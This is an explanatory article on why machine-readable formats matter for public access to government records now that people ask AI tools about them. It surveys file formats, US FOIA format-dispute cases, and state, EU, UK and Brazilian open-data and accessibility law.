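# Machine readability of government records as a condition of meaningful public access

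## What machine-readable means and how AI tools reach a record

A document or dataset is machine-readable if software can process it without a person's help and without loss of meaning. The term comes up mostly in two areas of public administration: open data, where governments publish information for anyone to reuse, and freedom of information, where people ask an agency for information it holds. A *government record* is any document or dataset a public body holds, whether it is released on request or published unprompted. Until recently, people who wanted a record usually read it themselves. Many now put their questions to an *AI intermediary*, meaning a chatbot, an AI search summary or an agent that reads the record for them and reports or acts on its contents. The form of the file therefore affects these people even if they never open it.

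### One budget, six files

An imaginary city budgets $3.95 million for parks and recreation in 2026 and $4.2 million in 2027. The printed budget table lists these amounts as 3,950 and 4,200, and a note at the top of the page reads "in thousands of dollars". The city could publish that page in at least six forms, and software would receive something different from each.

| Form | What software receives for the parks line |
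| --- | --- |
| Scan | Several million coloured dots, no characters |
| PDF with a text layer | `Parks and recreation`, `3,950`, `4,200`, each with a position on the page |
| Tagged PDF | The same characters, plus labels that make them cells in a table row |
| HTML page | `<tr><th>Parks and recreation</th><td>3,950</td><td>4,200</td></tr>` |
| CSV file | `Parks and recreation,3950,4200` under a row of column names |
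| API | `{"department": "Parks and recreation", "year": 2027, "amount_usd": 4200000}` |

A *scan* is a picture of a page. At 300 dots per inch, a scanned US letter page is stored as about 8.4 million dots, with no text, so a search of the file for "parks" finds nothing. Software has to recognise the letters from their shapes before it can work with the text.

A PDF with a *text layer* stores characters, so people can copy and search them. But the format was designed to make a page look the same everywhere, so the file mostly holds instructions for placing characters at positions and doesn't record the table itself. A *parser*, software that turns a page or file into text and tables that another program can use, has to infer from the alignment that 4,200 belongs under "2027". If a department leaves the 2026 cell blank, the file holds nothing there, and a poorly designed parser moves the 2027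 figure one column to the left. The text layer can also differ from the visible page. If a clerk scans a paper copy and runs character recognition on it, people see the image while software gets the recognised characters, including any mistakes.

A *tagged PDF* fixes much of this by also storing the document's structure, including headings, table cells and reading order. This helps only if the file is tagged correctly and the parser is written to use the tags. HTML has similar labels, and because the browser uses them to draw tables, a wrong label tends to be visible on the page. However, some sites build their tables with scripts after the page loads, so a program that doesn't run scripts gets a nearly empty page.

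CSV is a *structured format*, meaning it marks what each value is as well as where it sits. The scan, despite its faults, keeps the note that amounts are in thousands, but a CSV often omits it. Unless the city puts the unit in the column name or in the *metadata* (data about the record, such as its publisher, date and the meaning of its columns), someone using the file could conclude that the city will spend $4,200 on its parks.

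An *API*, an interface through which one program requests data from another in a fixed form, can return the amount with its year and unit attached. But the software has to know that the API exists and how to phrase the request. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open specification for connecting AI tools to data sources and services, partly solves this problem. *RADAR*, a World Bank preprint (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda 2026), describes two early government examples: the US Government Publishing Office's preview of an MCP server for its document repository, GovInfo, and an Indian server for official statistics.

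### Two legal definitions

In January 2019 Congress added a definition of machine-readable data to federal law. Under *44 U.S.C. § 3502* (2018), data are machine-readable if their format lets a computer process them easily "without human intervention while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". The section covers federal agencies, not cities, but it defines data as recorded information in any form or medium. A scanned budget therefore counts as data, though whether its format is machine-readable remains an open question.

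*Directive (EU) 2019/1024* (2019), on open data and the reuse of public-sector information, defines a machine-readable format in Article 2(13). A file format qualifies if its structure lets software easily find and pull out particular data, down to "individual statements of fact" and the way those are organised internally.

The two definitions sound alike, and for most files they give the same result, but the American one depends on whether meaning is lost and the European one on how the file is structured. The CSV file with the missing unit meets the European definition because software can identify its rows, columns and values. It could fail a strict reading of the American definition, because "in thousands" was part of what the numbers meant. The text layer is hard to classify under either definition, because software extracts prose from it fairly well but tables less reliably, and both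 definitions apply to formats rather than individual pages.

Neither definition requires an *open format*, one whose specification anyone may use without payment or a vendor's permission. Recital 35 of the directive's explanatory preamble, which courts use to interpret the directive, allows a machine-readable format to be proprietary. Congress listed machine readability and an open format as separate conditions for an "open Government data asset".

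An older American definition was blunter. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Machine-readable data*, the White House budget office once required "a standard computer language (not English text)", such as XML, and classed word-processing files, HTML and PDF as easy for people to read. Another copy of the article adds that such documents could qualify if they included "enhanced structural elements", which is more or less the argument for tagging a PDF.

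A scan may count as machine-readable now that AI models can transcribe it. The Open Data Handbook's *Machine readable* entry classes both scans and PDF tables as digital but not machine-readable, and explains that a computer would struggle to access the tables. That reason is weaker now, because a current model can turn a clean scanned page into text in seconds without help, which closely resembles processing "without human intervention".

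The word "ensuring" is a problem for scanned records. A transcription is a model's best estimate of the characters on the page, and if it turns 3,950 into 3,960, nothing in the output marks the mistake. Anyone who wants to be sure has to compare the transcript with the image, which is human intervention. Scans fit the European definition even less well, because an image of a page has no structure for software to use until a model adds it. The article itself requires a structured file. Recital 35 is arguably more flexible, since it excludes formats from which data "cannot easily" be extracted, and what counts as easy changes with the tools.

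The better reading is that a scan fails both tests, though its transcript might pass. An agency that published only the scan did not publish the transcript. If a scan passed whenever a model could transcribe it, the same unchanged file could have failed in 2019 and passed in 2026, and its status would depend on which model a given reader can afford.

Lawmakers drafted both texts before today's AI tools existed. The European definition dates from a 2013 amendment of the European Union's *Directive 2003/98/EC* (2003) and looks likely to outlast the current directive too. A May 2026 compromise draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a package that would merge several digital laws, would repeal the directive and copy the definition word for word into the Data Act. Member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*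 (2026). Talks on the final text can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### From question to answer

If a resident asks a chatbot how much the city will spend on parks next year, the tool has to find the budget, fetch it, parse it, interpret the figures, write an answer and cite its source.

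An AI tool finds records by searching the web or relies on what its model learned in training. Search engines depend on *crawlers*, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy them. If a government budget sits behind a search form, or is named `FY27_v3_final.pdf` and has no title, a crawler may have missed it or the search engine may rank it too low to be found. The tool then works from whatever else it found, perhaps last year's budget or a newspaper story about the draft.

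Fetching fails when the city's server blocks automated visitors, or when the table appears only after scripts run. Jordan and colleagues, who tested how well AI systems can describe and reach public services in 166 countries, note that an agent's user gets "no signal that the agent was blocked" and learns only that the task did not complete. The user of a chatbot that has other sources may not learn even that, because the chatbot can answer from those instead.

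The tool then parses the record, and a parsing error can shift a column so that the 2026 figure appears under 2027. Even when the parsing is perfect, the model may read 4,200 as dollars, mistake the proposed budget for the adopted one, or miss that the city lists new playgrounds in a separate table of capital projects. Good metadata helps most with these later mistakes, because they concern what the numbers represent.

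When writing the answer, the model may drop the word "proposed" or fill a gap from its training data. The citation may lead to the budget office's home page, or to the right 400-page PDF with no page number.

The resident sees one sentence with a figure in it. Some failures are noticeable, since a tool may report that it could not open a page, and a resident might doubt that a city spends only $4,200 on all its parks. But a resident can't tell from the answer that a figure came from the wrong column or an out-of-date source, because "$3.95 million" looks as trustworthy as "$4.2 million".

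Errors also compound across the steps, so a tool can be fairly good at each one and still be wrong quite often. If each of the six steps worked 95% of the time, independently, the whole chain would work about 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power is 0.735). The 95% rate is hypothetical, and real steps are not independent, since a badly made file causes trouble at several of them at once.

An agency controls where a file is stored, who or what can access it, its format and how well the metadata explain it. It does not control the AI model, and it seldom learns what answers the model produces. Zable and Verhulst (2026), in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, drew on two workshops with nineteen senior practitioners and reported that AI systems working from unofficial or outdated material give wrong answers that public institutions have little ability to see or correct. This is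 expert judgement, not measurement, but the mechanism is clear, since the conversations take place on a company's servers, where the agency cannot normally see them.

### How many people ask this way

The best evidence on how people use AI search summaries comes from the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. Of 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits. Hardly anyone follows a citation, so in practice it offers very little protection against an inaccurate summary. Government sites made up 6% of the sources in the summaries and 2% of those in standard results.

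The summaries do not explain the whole gap in clicks. Google showed them mostly for longer searches and for questions (60% of searches that began with a word like "who" or "why" got one, against 8% of searches of one or two words), and someone who asks a question may want only a sentence back. The figures are also old for a subject that changes this quickly. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026) reports that Google's conversational search, AI Mode, has since passed a billion monthly users and that its queries have more than doubled every quarter since its launch.

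The newest figures on government questions come from the first edition of Google's ATLAS study, from July 2026, which covers about 15 million de-identified interactions with the Gemini app, AI Mode and the Gemini API. Google compared Americans' non-work conversations with the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend their days. Government services and civic obligations showed the widest gap of any subject, at about twenty to one, according to Search Engine Journal. Jordan and colleagues report that around half of these conversations happen outside standard working hours.

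A ratio of twenty to one can still mean a small share of AI conversations, because it is relative to a very small number. If government errands took up 0.1% of people's free time, they would make up 2% of conversations. The ratio also compares conversations with hours, which are different measures. The study does support the conclusion that people turn to AI for government business far more readily than the time they spend on it would suggest.

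In Australia, a survey of more than 5,000 people by the consultancy Publicis Sapient (2025) found that 21% use generative AI to find information about government services. The share was 29% among people who use AI daily, a group the firm puts at 51% of Australians, up from 40% in 2024. If those shares come from the same sample, about 13% of people who don't use AI daily also use it to find this information. The firm sells digital services and urges governments to make their sites machine-readable, so it has an interest in the result. The survey also relies on people's accounts of their own habits, which are weaker evidence than Pew's browsing logs. It found that only 34% of people went first to official websites at key moments in life, while 55% turned to friends and family and 42% to Google.

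None of these studies counts the people who rely on an AI tool's account of a particular record, such as a budget or an inspection report, but they do show that the resident with the parks question is an ordinary case. Suppose the invented city has published its budget only as a scan. Anyone can download it, and a patient person can read the parks line and the note that figures are in thousands. For the chatbot, though, the same file may be what Zable and Verhulst call "technically public but effectively unusable for machines". Is a record accessible if people can open it but their tools cannot read it?

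## What records law and open-data law require about format

The format requirements for a government record depend largely on how a person gets it. Someone who requests a record from a US federal agency can specify the format, and a judge can order the agency to supply the record that way. If the person or their chatbot finds the record on the agency's website instead, publication laws apply, which set higher standards for files but mostly leave enforcement to officials.

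### The right to name a format

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. For thirty years the Act let agencies choose the format. In 1984 a federal court in Washington allowed the Interior Department to supply microfiche to a man who had asked for computer tape.

Since the E-FOIA Amendments of 1996 (Public Law 104-231), 5 U.S.C. § 552(a)(3)(B) has required agencies to provide a record in the format the requester chooses if the record is "readily reproducible" in that format. The same provision requires agencies to make reasonable efforts to keep their records in reproducible formats.

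A requester who is refused can sue in federal district court, where the agency must justify the refusal and the judge decides the matter afresh. Format disputes are a partial exception, because Congress told judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement about whether it can reproduce a record. This gives agencies an advantage, since they know their own computer systems and requesters usually don't.

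### Nine tax returns

Form 990 is the annual return in which American tax-exempt organisations report their income, spending and executive pay to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The returns are public, apart from some details such as donors' names. In March 2013 Public.Resource.org, a nonprofit that puts government records online, asked the IRS for nine organisations' returns in the Modernized e-File (MeF) format. The organisations had filed in this structured format, and the IRS still held the returns in it.

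The IRS refused, replying that MeF data were not a recognisable record but "a continuous string of numbers" that included confidential information, according to the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Public.Resource.org v. United States Internal Revenue Service* (2015). Since 1998 the agency had converted the returns people requested into image files, including returns filed electronically as data that software could read. Staff then redacted the images, removing the parts that the law allows or requires an agency to withhold, and sent them out at a cost of about $1.63 a return.

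The IRS first argued that tax law, not FOIA, governed these requests. Judge William Orrick rejected that argument in 2014, according to *IRS Ordered to Make Non-Profit Form 990s Available*, by the plaintiff's law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine. The IRS then objected to the cost. It had no procedure for redacting MeF files, and it estimated that creating one and training staff would cost $6,200, or about $689 a return, more than four hundred times the cost of an image.

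Public.Resource.org disputed the estimate. Orrick assumed it was correct but still ruled against the IRS in January 2015. The agency had cited budget cuts, staff losses and a freeze on new technology projects, but Orrick answered that a lack of money does not excuse an agency from FOIA. He saw no evidence that producing nine returns would disrupt the IRS or even the employees who handled requests. He also rejected the argument that the IRS would need new procedures, since an agency could then refuse any format it had never supplied before. The IRS had also called the request "unique", but Orrick noted that its request form offered only two kinds of image file, which probably explained why nobody had asked for anything else.

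Orrick rejected Public.Resource.org's argument that the burden on an agency is irrelevant once the agency already holds a record in the requested format. He held that an agency can still refuse if it has compelling evidence that the request would significantly burden or interfere with its work. A cost of $6,200 did not meet that standard, especially since the government described much of it as "one-time expenses", which later requests might help to recoup.

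Orrick expressly did not decide whether a broader request would be too burdensome. The IRS had estimated the cost of building software for every future request, but he set those estimates aside as irrelevant to the nine returns in front of him. This limits the ruling more than its tone suggests, because structured data is most useful in large volumes. A person can read nine returns as images, but comparing executive pay across every hospital in the country requires data. Someone who asked for all the electronic returns would have faced the larger estimates. However, Orrick also found that additional requests would cost significantly less than the first nine, so his reasoning favours moderately larger requests.

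In November 2015 the court awarded Public.Resource.org $238,125.62 in legal fees and $1,272.46 in costs, according to the Justice Department's *Public.Resource.org v. IRS* (2015). The government owed about 39 times what it had said the nine returns would cost. Enforcing the format clause took nearly two years from request to order, and the plaintiff had lawyers who, by its account, worked without charge. Most people who want a spreadsheet instead of a scan will not find such lawyers, and an agency can usually rely on that.

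### What "readily" means

Orrick's ruling came from a trial court, so other judges may follow it but don't have to. Orrick relied on a stronger precedent, *TPS, Inc. v. United States Department of Defense* (2003), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in nine western states.

TPS sold information about government contracts. It asked a Defense Department unit for two data files in compressed ("zipped") form, and the unit declined. The department's regulations required staff to honour a format request only if doing so was "business as usual". TPS submitted sworn statements that the department regularly sent zipped files to companies. The trial judge disregarded them because those companies might have received the files under contracts rather than FOIA.

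The appeals court held that this reading was too narrow because the test covers the agency's ordinary work as a whole. The court thought it would be "anomalous" for an agency to use a format every day but withhold it from requesters. If an agency already produces records in a format for anyone, supplying that format to one more person is not an unreasonable burden unless the agency has "specific, compelling evidence" that it is. The appeals court returned the case to the trial court to find out what the department normally did, without ordering the department to send zipped files.

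A budget office that emails Excel files to its auditors will struggle to argue that giving a journalist records in the same format is a hardship.

The most careful reading of the clause is in *Scudder v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2014), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Jeffrey Scudder, a longtime CIA employee, wanted electronic copies of 419 articles from the agency's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, having narrowed an original list of nearly 2,000. The CIA offered paper copies, although Scudder knew it held searchable PDFs and had told it where on its servers to look. The agency argued that its security arrangements prevented it from readily producing electronic copies for any requester, because it would have to print the files from its classified system and scan the printouts. It proposed to charge more for the scans than for the paper copies.

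Judge Beryl Howell held that an agency must convert a record if it can do so with reasonable effort, and she rejected both sides' readings of the law. Scudder argued that "readily reproducible" simply means technically possible. But Congress used "technically feasible" elsewhere in FOIA, so the different wording presumably has a different meaning, and the effort involved counts. The CIA argued that requesters may choose only among formats in which a record already exists. Howell called this a "cramped reading" and said it would let an agency that kept its emails only electronically refuse to print one.

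She also limited the weight that judges owe to agencies' statements. Deference "is not equivalent to acquiescence", she wrote, quoting an earlier case. The CIA had sworn that its document system could not export PDFs, and Scudder had sworn that he had used it to do so. Howell also observed that the CIA had created the security procedures it cited as the obstacle. She ruled for neither side and allowed Scudder to collect evidence from the agency. His personal knowledge was decisive, because an outsider would have had little with which to contradict the CIA.

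Howell's opinion also explains a 2006 appeals decision about a prisoner who asked the Bureau of Prisons for electronic records. The bureau offered paper because security rules barred him from receiving electronic files. The appeals court held that the format clause concerns what the agency can produce, not who is asking. On that reasoning, an agency cannot refuse to provide a CSV file because the requester intends to give it to a chatbot.

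Requesters sometimes lose disputes over format. In *Mann v. The United States of America* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon ruled against Mark Mann, an engineer who prepared survey files for highway contractors and wanted the design data for a road project in XML. The Department of Transportation gave him 21 files in the formats it used but refused to make XML versions. It did not keep XML files, and its designers did not normally create them at any stage. Conversion took five steps, including one that turned the finished file back into the earlier format to check for errors, and the department estimated that the work would take 24 to 40 hours.

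Judge Ann Aiken agreed that this was an undue burden. The department had given Mann XML files in response to two earlier requests, but she held that two occasions in seven years did not make XML its usual practice. She did require the department to provide the data as CSV, which it already gave to its contractors.

Cost alone doesn't explain why *Mann* came out differently from the Form 990 case. At $100 an hour, the 40 hours of work in *Mann* would cost $4,000, less than the $6,200 that Orrick found insufficient. A better explanation is what each agency already had and what each requester had received. The IRS already held the files Public.Resource.org wanted, while the Department of Transportation would have had to make new ones. Mann could also convert the design files himself, whereas nobody can reliably turn a picture of a tax return back into the original data. Aiken also gave some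 weight to Mann's commercial motive, which is hard to reconcile with the prisoner's case.

None of the judges in these rulings had to decide whether a requester can demand the text of a record that an agency holds only as a scan. Under Howell's reading, the lack of a text version does not settle the question, and conversion has become much easier since 2014. If "readily" refers to effort, the duty to convert grows as the tools improve. Agencies would reply, with support from *Mann*, that they are entitled to check a conversion before they release it, and checking a long transcript against its images can take far longer than making it. A requester who would accept an unchecked transcript has a good argument that the agency should supply one and label it as unchecked, though the requester could also make that transcript at home.

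### What the IRS and Congress did next

The IRS appealed, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Recent court decision supports better open data on America's nonprofits*. In June 2016, however, the IRS (2016) announced that data from electronically filed Form 990s would be publicly available in a machine-readable format for the first time, through Amazon's cloud service, going back to 2011 and without donor information. The Sunlight Foundation's *IRS opens up Form 990 data* (2016) traces the decision to Orrick's order, which concerned only nine returns. Orrick had declined to consider the release of the whole electronic collection.

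In July 2019, Congress passed the Taxpayer First Act, which requires all tax-exempt organisations that file these returns to do so electronically for tax years beginning after the Act became law, as the Colorado Secretary of State's *New Law Requires Electronic Filing of Forms 990* explains. The Act also requires the IRS to publish the data in machine-readable form, but sets no date. The IRS has to release them "as soon as practicable", in the words of Venable's *IRS Reform Law Expands Mandatory Electronic Filing of Nonprofit Tax Returns* (2019).

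The IRS fell badly behind in releasing nonprofit tax returns between 2020 and 2023. ProPublica's *IRS Hasn't Released Nearly Half Million Nonprofit Tax Records* reports that the backlog at one point reached nearly half a million returns. State charity regulators wrote to the agency to complain. The delay was partly due to a privacy failure. In 2022 the IRS accidentally posted nonpublic forms, and when it discovered this in August it took down nearly two years' worth of documents. Several months later it posted the nonpublic forms again and blamed a contractor, according to ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer Adds a Million New Form 990s*. The IRS's earlier concern about confidential data was reasonable, but its remedy of converting everything to images was not.

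The IRS now releases the files in monthly batches, and its download page lists XML files for 2026. Format is no longer the main complaint. The Aspen Institute's *IRS Comments 2025 Form 990 Series* (2025) describes a roughly month-long outage earlier that year and objects that people must download more than a terabyte to work out which returns are new. Almost nobody could use an AI tool to look up one charity that way, even though every file is machine-readable. In practice, people depend on intermediaries such as ProPublica, which loads the returns into a searchable database.

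The history of Form 990 data shows the limits of format laws even under favorable conditions. The records were public, the data were already structured, a court ruled for the requester, and Congress wrote the result into law, yet the public still waited years for some of the returns. A format requirement does not address delay, and a duty to publish does little to prevent it without a deadline.

### Two state rules on spreadsheets

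FOIA covers only federal agencies. Cities, schools and state departments follow state law, and those laws differ on what a requester gets when the record is a spreadsheet.

Kelly Roe asked a Kansas county hospital for electronic copies of files that its staff had made in Word, PowerPoint and Excel. The hospital offered printouts, though it never claimed that it couldn't send the files. An enforcement unit in the state attorney general's office and the Court of Appeals both sided with the hospital because the Kansas Open Records Act has no clause about formats.

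The Supreme Court of Kansas reversed that decision in *Roe v. Phillips County Hospital* (2023). The Act gives people a right to "copies" of public records, and it defines a record as recorded information "regardless of form". The court concluded that the form is part of the information. An Excel file may contain formulas that show how a figure was calculated, and a printout loses them: "Plainly, hard copies do not 'embed' anything." A copy must therefore match the format in which the agency keeps the record. By the same reasoning, a person who asks for a record kept on paper is entitled only to paper. If the agency later scans that paper, the scan becomes a separate public record that people can request.

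Georgia's statute lets a requester choose the format in which the agency keeps the data or a standard export format, such as a plain text file, if the agency's existing software can produce one, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Electronic records*. The agency cannot refuse because staff would have to enter a search or filter. If the requester wants the underlying data in the format the agency uses, the agency cannot refer them to a website instead. Wisconsin agencies, by contrast, do not have to create a new record by extracting information and compiling it in a new format.

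Suppose the invented city from the previous section keeps its budget in Excel and publishes only a scan. Under the Kansas rule, a resident who asks for the file gets the workbook, including the formulas and the note that amounts are in thousands. Under the Georgia rule, the resident could get either the same workbook or a plain text export, which some software could read more easily but which would lose the formulas and possibly the note. The Kansas copy is safer for someone using an AI tool. If the city had only a paper budget, neither rule would get the resident a table.

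All of this requires the resident to know that a better file exists, ask for it and wait. A chatbot that answers in a few seconds can use only what the city has already published.

### Publishing without a request

FOIA requires agencies to publish certain records online, including staff manuals that affect the public, final opinions in cases they decide, and any released record that people have requested three or more times. But the law requires only "an electronic format", and a scanned image seems to satisfy that wording, even for frequently requested records.

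The OPEN Government Data Act of January 2019, the source of the federal definition of machine-readable data, requires agencies to make their public data assets machine-readable, available in an open format, free of most restrictions on reuse, and based on an open standard. Agencies must also keep an inventory of their data and list it in a federal catalogue, Data.gov. Public data assets include data that people could obtain through FOIA, so the duty applies even if nobody has requested the data.

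One weakness of the Act is that it covers data assets, which it defines as collections of data elements or datasets that may be grouped together. A table of inspection results clearly qualifies, but a letter, contract or 90-page report fits much less naturally, even though the Act defines data broadly. An agency could comply in good faith for every dataset it holds and still leave its documents as scans.

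The other weakness is enforcement. The Act gives the public no right to sue, and several of its duties apply "in accordance with guidance" from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies. Congress gave OMB one year to issue guidance, but OMB took six. Its Memorandum M-25-05 of January 2025 explains how agencies should inventory their data, plan its release and describe it with standard metadata. An agency that ignores the memorandum answers to OMB and perhaps to congressional auditors. A citizen could try a general lawsuit over agency inaction, but courts are reluctant to supervise such broad duties and usually require a specific act that the agency failed to perform.

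FOIA, though older than the open-data law, is therefore still the practical remedy for a badly formatted federal dataset. A person can request the data, name a structured format, and sue if the agency refuses.

The Financial Data Transparency Act of December 2022 requires financial regulators to adopt common standards that make the data reported by banks, companies and other firms fully searchable and machine-readable. Data that the regulators publish must be free to download and, where appropriate, available through an API, but nobody outside government can use the Act to demand a particular file. The Treasury and eight regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, proposed joint standards in August 2024 but missed the December 2024 statutory deadline for final ones. Each regulator's own rules must follow the joint standards and have up to two years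 to take effect, so the delay postpones them too.

### The EU, the UK and Brazil

The EU's Open Data Directive governs the reuse of documents that national law already makes accessible. Article 5 requires public bodies to make them available in any existing format and, "where possible and appropriate", in formats that are open and machine-readable, along with their metadata. Bodies need not create or adapt documents when that would take disproportionate effort "going beyond a simple operation". This resembles the American test of what is readily reproducible, but gives bodies more room to refuse. A town with a scanned archive can probably leave it as it is, but exporting a budget from a spreadsheet is surely a simple operation.

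The directive sets much stricter requirements for *high-value datasets*, which the European Commission selects from six fields: geospatial data, earth observation and the environment, weather, statistics, companies and their ownership, and mobility. Public bodies must provide these in machine-readable form through an API and, where relevant, as a bulk download, in most cases free of charge. The Commission's list has applied since June 2024. The law therefore requires public bodies to provide a company's registration details in a format an AI tool can read and through an API it can use, but a single city's budget is not on the list.

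People enforce the directive through national law, which must offer some means of redress, and the Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement it. The Digital Omnibus would change the rules' legal form more than their content, moving them from a directive, which each state turns into its own legislation, to a regulation, which binds public bodies directly. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would also let public bodies charge very large companies more and set special conditions for them, which could affect some firms that run AI intermediaries. The directive remains in force for now.

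Since 2013, section 11(1A) of the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has required public authorities to supply a requested dataset in a form "capable of re-use", so far as reasonably practicable, if the requester prefers an electronic copy. The Act defines a dataset narrowly, as factual information that an authority collected in the course of its work and has not materially altered, excluding official statistics and the products of analysis. A log of pothole repairs qualifies, but a budget arguably doesn't, because it records decisions about future spending.

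The general rule in section 11 fills some of the gap. In 2014 the Court of Appeal held, in a dispute over a request for Excel files, that a requester can state a preference for a particular software format. The authority must then follow that preference if it is reasonably practicable. Authorities also normally have to publish a dataset that someone has requested, and keep it updated, unless they decide that this is not appropriate. Enforcement is cheaper than in the United States because a requester can complain to the information regulator for free and without a lawyer. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

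Brazil's 2011 access to information law is the most explicit about access by software. Article 8 requires public bodies at every level of government to publish information of general interest on official websites. The sites must let people save reports in several electronic formats, including open ones such as spreadsheets and text. They must also allow automated access by external systems in open, structured and machine-readable formats, and document the formats they use. The article also requires the sites to be accessible to people with disabilities, a subject that most countries regulate separately. Municipalities with up to 10,000 inhabitants are exempt from the website duty but must still publish budget data online.

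Most of the other laws are about the file. An agency could satisfy the OPEN Government Data Act's definition of machine-readable with a CSV file on a server that blocks all automated visitors. Under the Brazilian law, blocking them is itself a problem. Its drafters were not thinking of chatbots in 2011, but the term "external systems" is broad enough to include them. The law does not define how much automated traffic a site must accept. Limits that protect a server from overload are probably compatible with it, but a blanket block on automated readers is much harder to defend. Federal prosecutors have sued municipalities over deficient transparency websites, so the duty has some force, but a person whose tool cannot read a site has no quick remedy.

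| Law | Who can demand what format | Records covered | Enforcement | Are automated readers mentioned? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US FOIA | Any requester, any format the agency can readily reproduce | Federal agency records, unless exempt | Lawsuit in federal court; winners can recover legal fees | No |
| Kansas Open Records Act | Any requester, a copy in the format the agency keeps | State and local records | Lawsuit in state court | No |
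| Georgia Open Records Act | Any requester, the format the agency keeps or a standard export | State and local electronic records and data fields | Lawsuit in state court | No |
| Taxpayer First Act | Nobody individually; the IRS must publish machine-readable data | Returns of tax-exempt organisations | Congressional oversight; no fixed deadline | Only through the word "machine-readable" |
| OPEN Government Data Act | Nobody individually; agencies must publish in machine-readable, open formats | Federal public data assets | OMB and congressional auditors | Only in the definition of machine-readable |
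| Financial Data Transparency Act | Nobody individually; regulators must set data standards | Data that financial regulators collect and publish | The regulators' own rules | Yes, APIs where appropriate |
| EU Open Data Directive | People who reuse documents, in existing formats and in open, machine-readable ones where possible | Documents already accessible under national law; stricter rules for high-value datasets | National review bodies and courts; the Commission against member states | Yes, APIs for high-value and real-time data |
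| UK Freedom of Information Act | Any requester, a reusable electronic copy where reasonably practicable | Datasets, narrowly defined; a weaker format preference for other information | Free complaint to the regulator, then a tribunal | No |
| Brazil's access to information law | Nobody individually for websites; public bodies must offer open, structured formats | Information of general interest on official websites | Oversight bodies, prosecutors and courts | Yes, automated access by external systems |

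## What accessibility rules add

FOIA arguably lets a federal agency publish its records as scans, but disability law does not, because it protects people who use a *screen reader*. This software speaks the contents of a page or sends them to a braille display, and a scan contains no text for it to read. Accessibility rules therefore require real characters, headings and marked tables, most of which a parser also needs. The rules also cover letters and reports, which open-data laws mostly miss.

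### Three laws and their dates

Since January 2018, standards under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act have required federal agencies' public-facing electronic content, including documents, to meet levels A and AA of the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0. An agency that posts a released record must make it accessible unless that would be an undue burden, in which case it must still provide the information to people with disabilities in another way. Older content that met the previous standards can stay as it is until someone alters it.

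States, cities and public schools are covered by Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which for decades had no technical standard for websites. In April 2024, the Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability; Accessibility of Web Information and Services* adopted WCAG 2.1, levels A and AA, as that standard. WCAG 2.1 adds twelve criteria to the version federal agencies follow. Most of them concern phones, low vision and interactive controls, so the two versions have nearly the same requirements for a budget published as a PDF.

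The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved both compliance deadlines back by a year, four days before the first was due on April 24, 2026. Public bodies serving 50,000 people or more now have until April 26, 2027. Smaller ones, and special districts such as water boards, have until April 26, 2028. The department also plans to reconsider the substance of the rule, but it expects to enforce the new dates if it proposes no changes. The general duty not to discriminate applies throughout.

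Disability groups objected to the delay, and the National Federation of the Blind challenged it in court in May (*NFB v. DOJ*, 2026). QualityLogic, a testing company with an interest in the rule, counted 189 public comments on the delay, with 85 opposed and 41 in support. Only four called for repeal.

The 2024 rule has two exceptions that are important for records. Archived content is exempt if it predates the body's compliance deadline, is kept only for reference, research or recordkeeping, has not changed since archiving, and is stored in a clearly labelled archive. PDFs, word-processing files, presentations and spreadsheets that were online before the deadline are also exempt, unless people currently use them to apply for, gain access to or take part in a public service.

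Both exceptions cover material from before the compliance date, so delaying that date enlarged them. If the invented city has 50,000 residents or more and posted its 2027 budget as a scan in late 2026, the file now probably counts as a preexisting document. Under the original schedule, the city would have had to make it accessible. A resident preparing for a budget hearing could argue that the exception doesn't apply, because the hearing is a public service and residents use the budget to take part in it. Either way, a blind resident can still ask for an accessible copy under the general duty.

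The EU's Web Accessibility Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/2102, has applied to almost all public-sector websites since September 2020. Its technical standard, EN 301 549, incorporates WCAG 2.1 at levels A and AA. Files in office formats, including PDF, are exempt if they went online before September 23, 2018, unless a public body needs them for active administrative work. Because that date is fixed, newer files don't become exempt as they age. Public bodies can also claim an exemption on the grounds that compliance would be a disproportionate burden.

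The directive lets more people complain than the American laws do. Section 508 and the ADA give rights to people with disabilities, so a sighted resident whose chatbot can't read a scan benefits only if someone else enforces those rights. Under the directive, every public website must have a feedback mechanism through which "any person" can report a failure or request exempt information.

### What each requirement gives a screen reader and a parser

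WCAG criterion 1.3.1 requires that software be able to determine the structure a sighted reader sees in the layout, and the guidelines' definitions specify that this must work from "author-supplied data". In a PDF, that data goes in the tags. Tagging is therefore a legal requirement in practice for any covered PDF with headings or tables, although the WCAG criteria do not mention tagged PDF. PDF/UA, a separate standard, has detailed rules for the tags. Section 508 requires certain authoring software to be able to export PDF/UA files, but it does not require every document to meet that standard.

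| Requirement | What a screen reader gains | What a parser gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real text | Words to speak | Characters it doesn't have to recognise from shapes |
| Marked headings | A way to jump straight to "Parks and recreation" | Section boundaries, so each table stays with its heading |
| Marked table headers | "Parks and recreation, 2027" announced with 4,200 | The row and column of each figure, even next to a blank cell |
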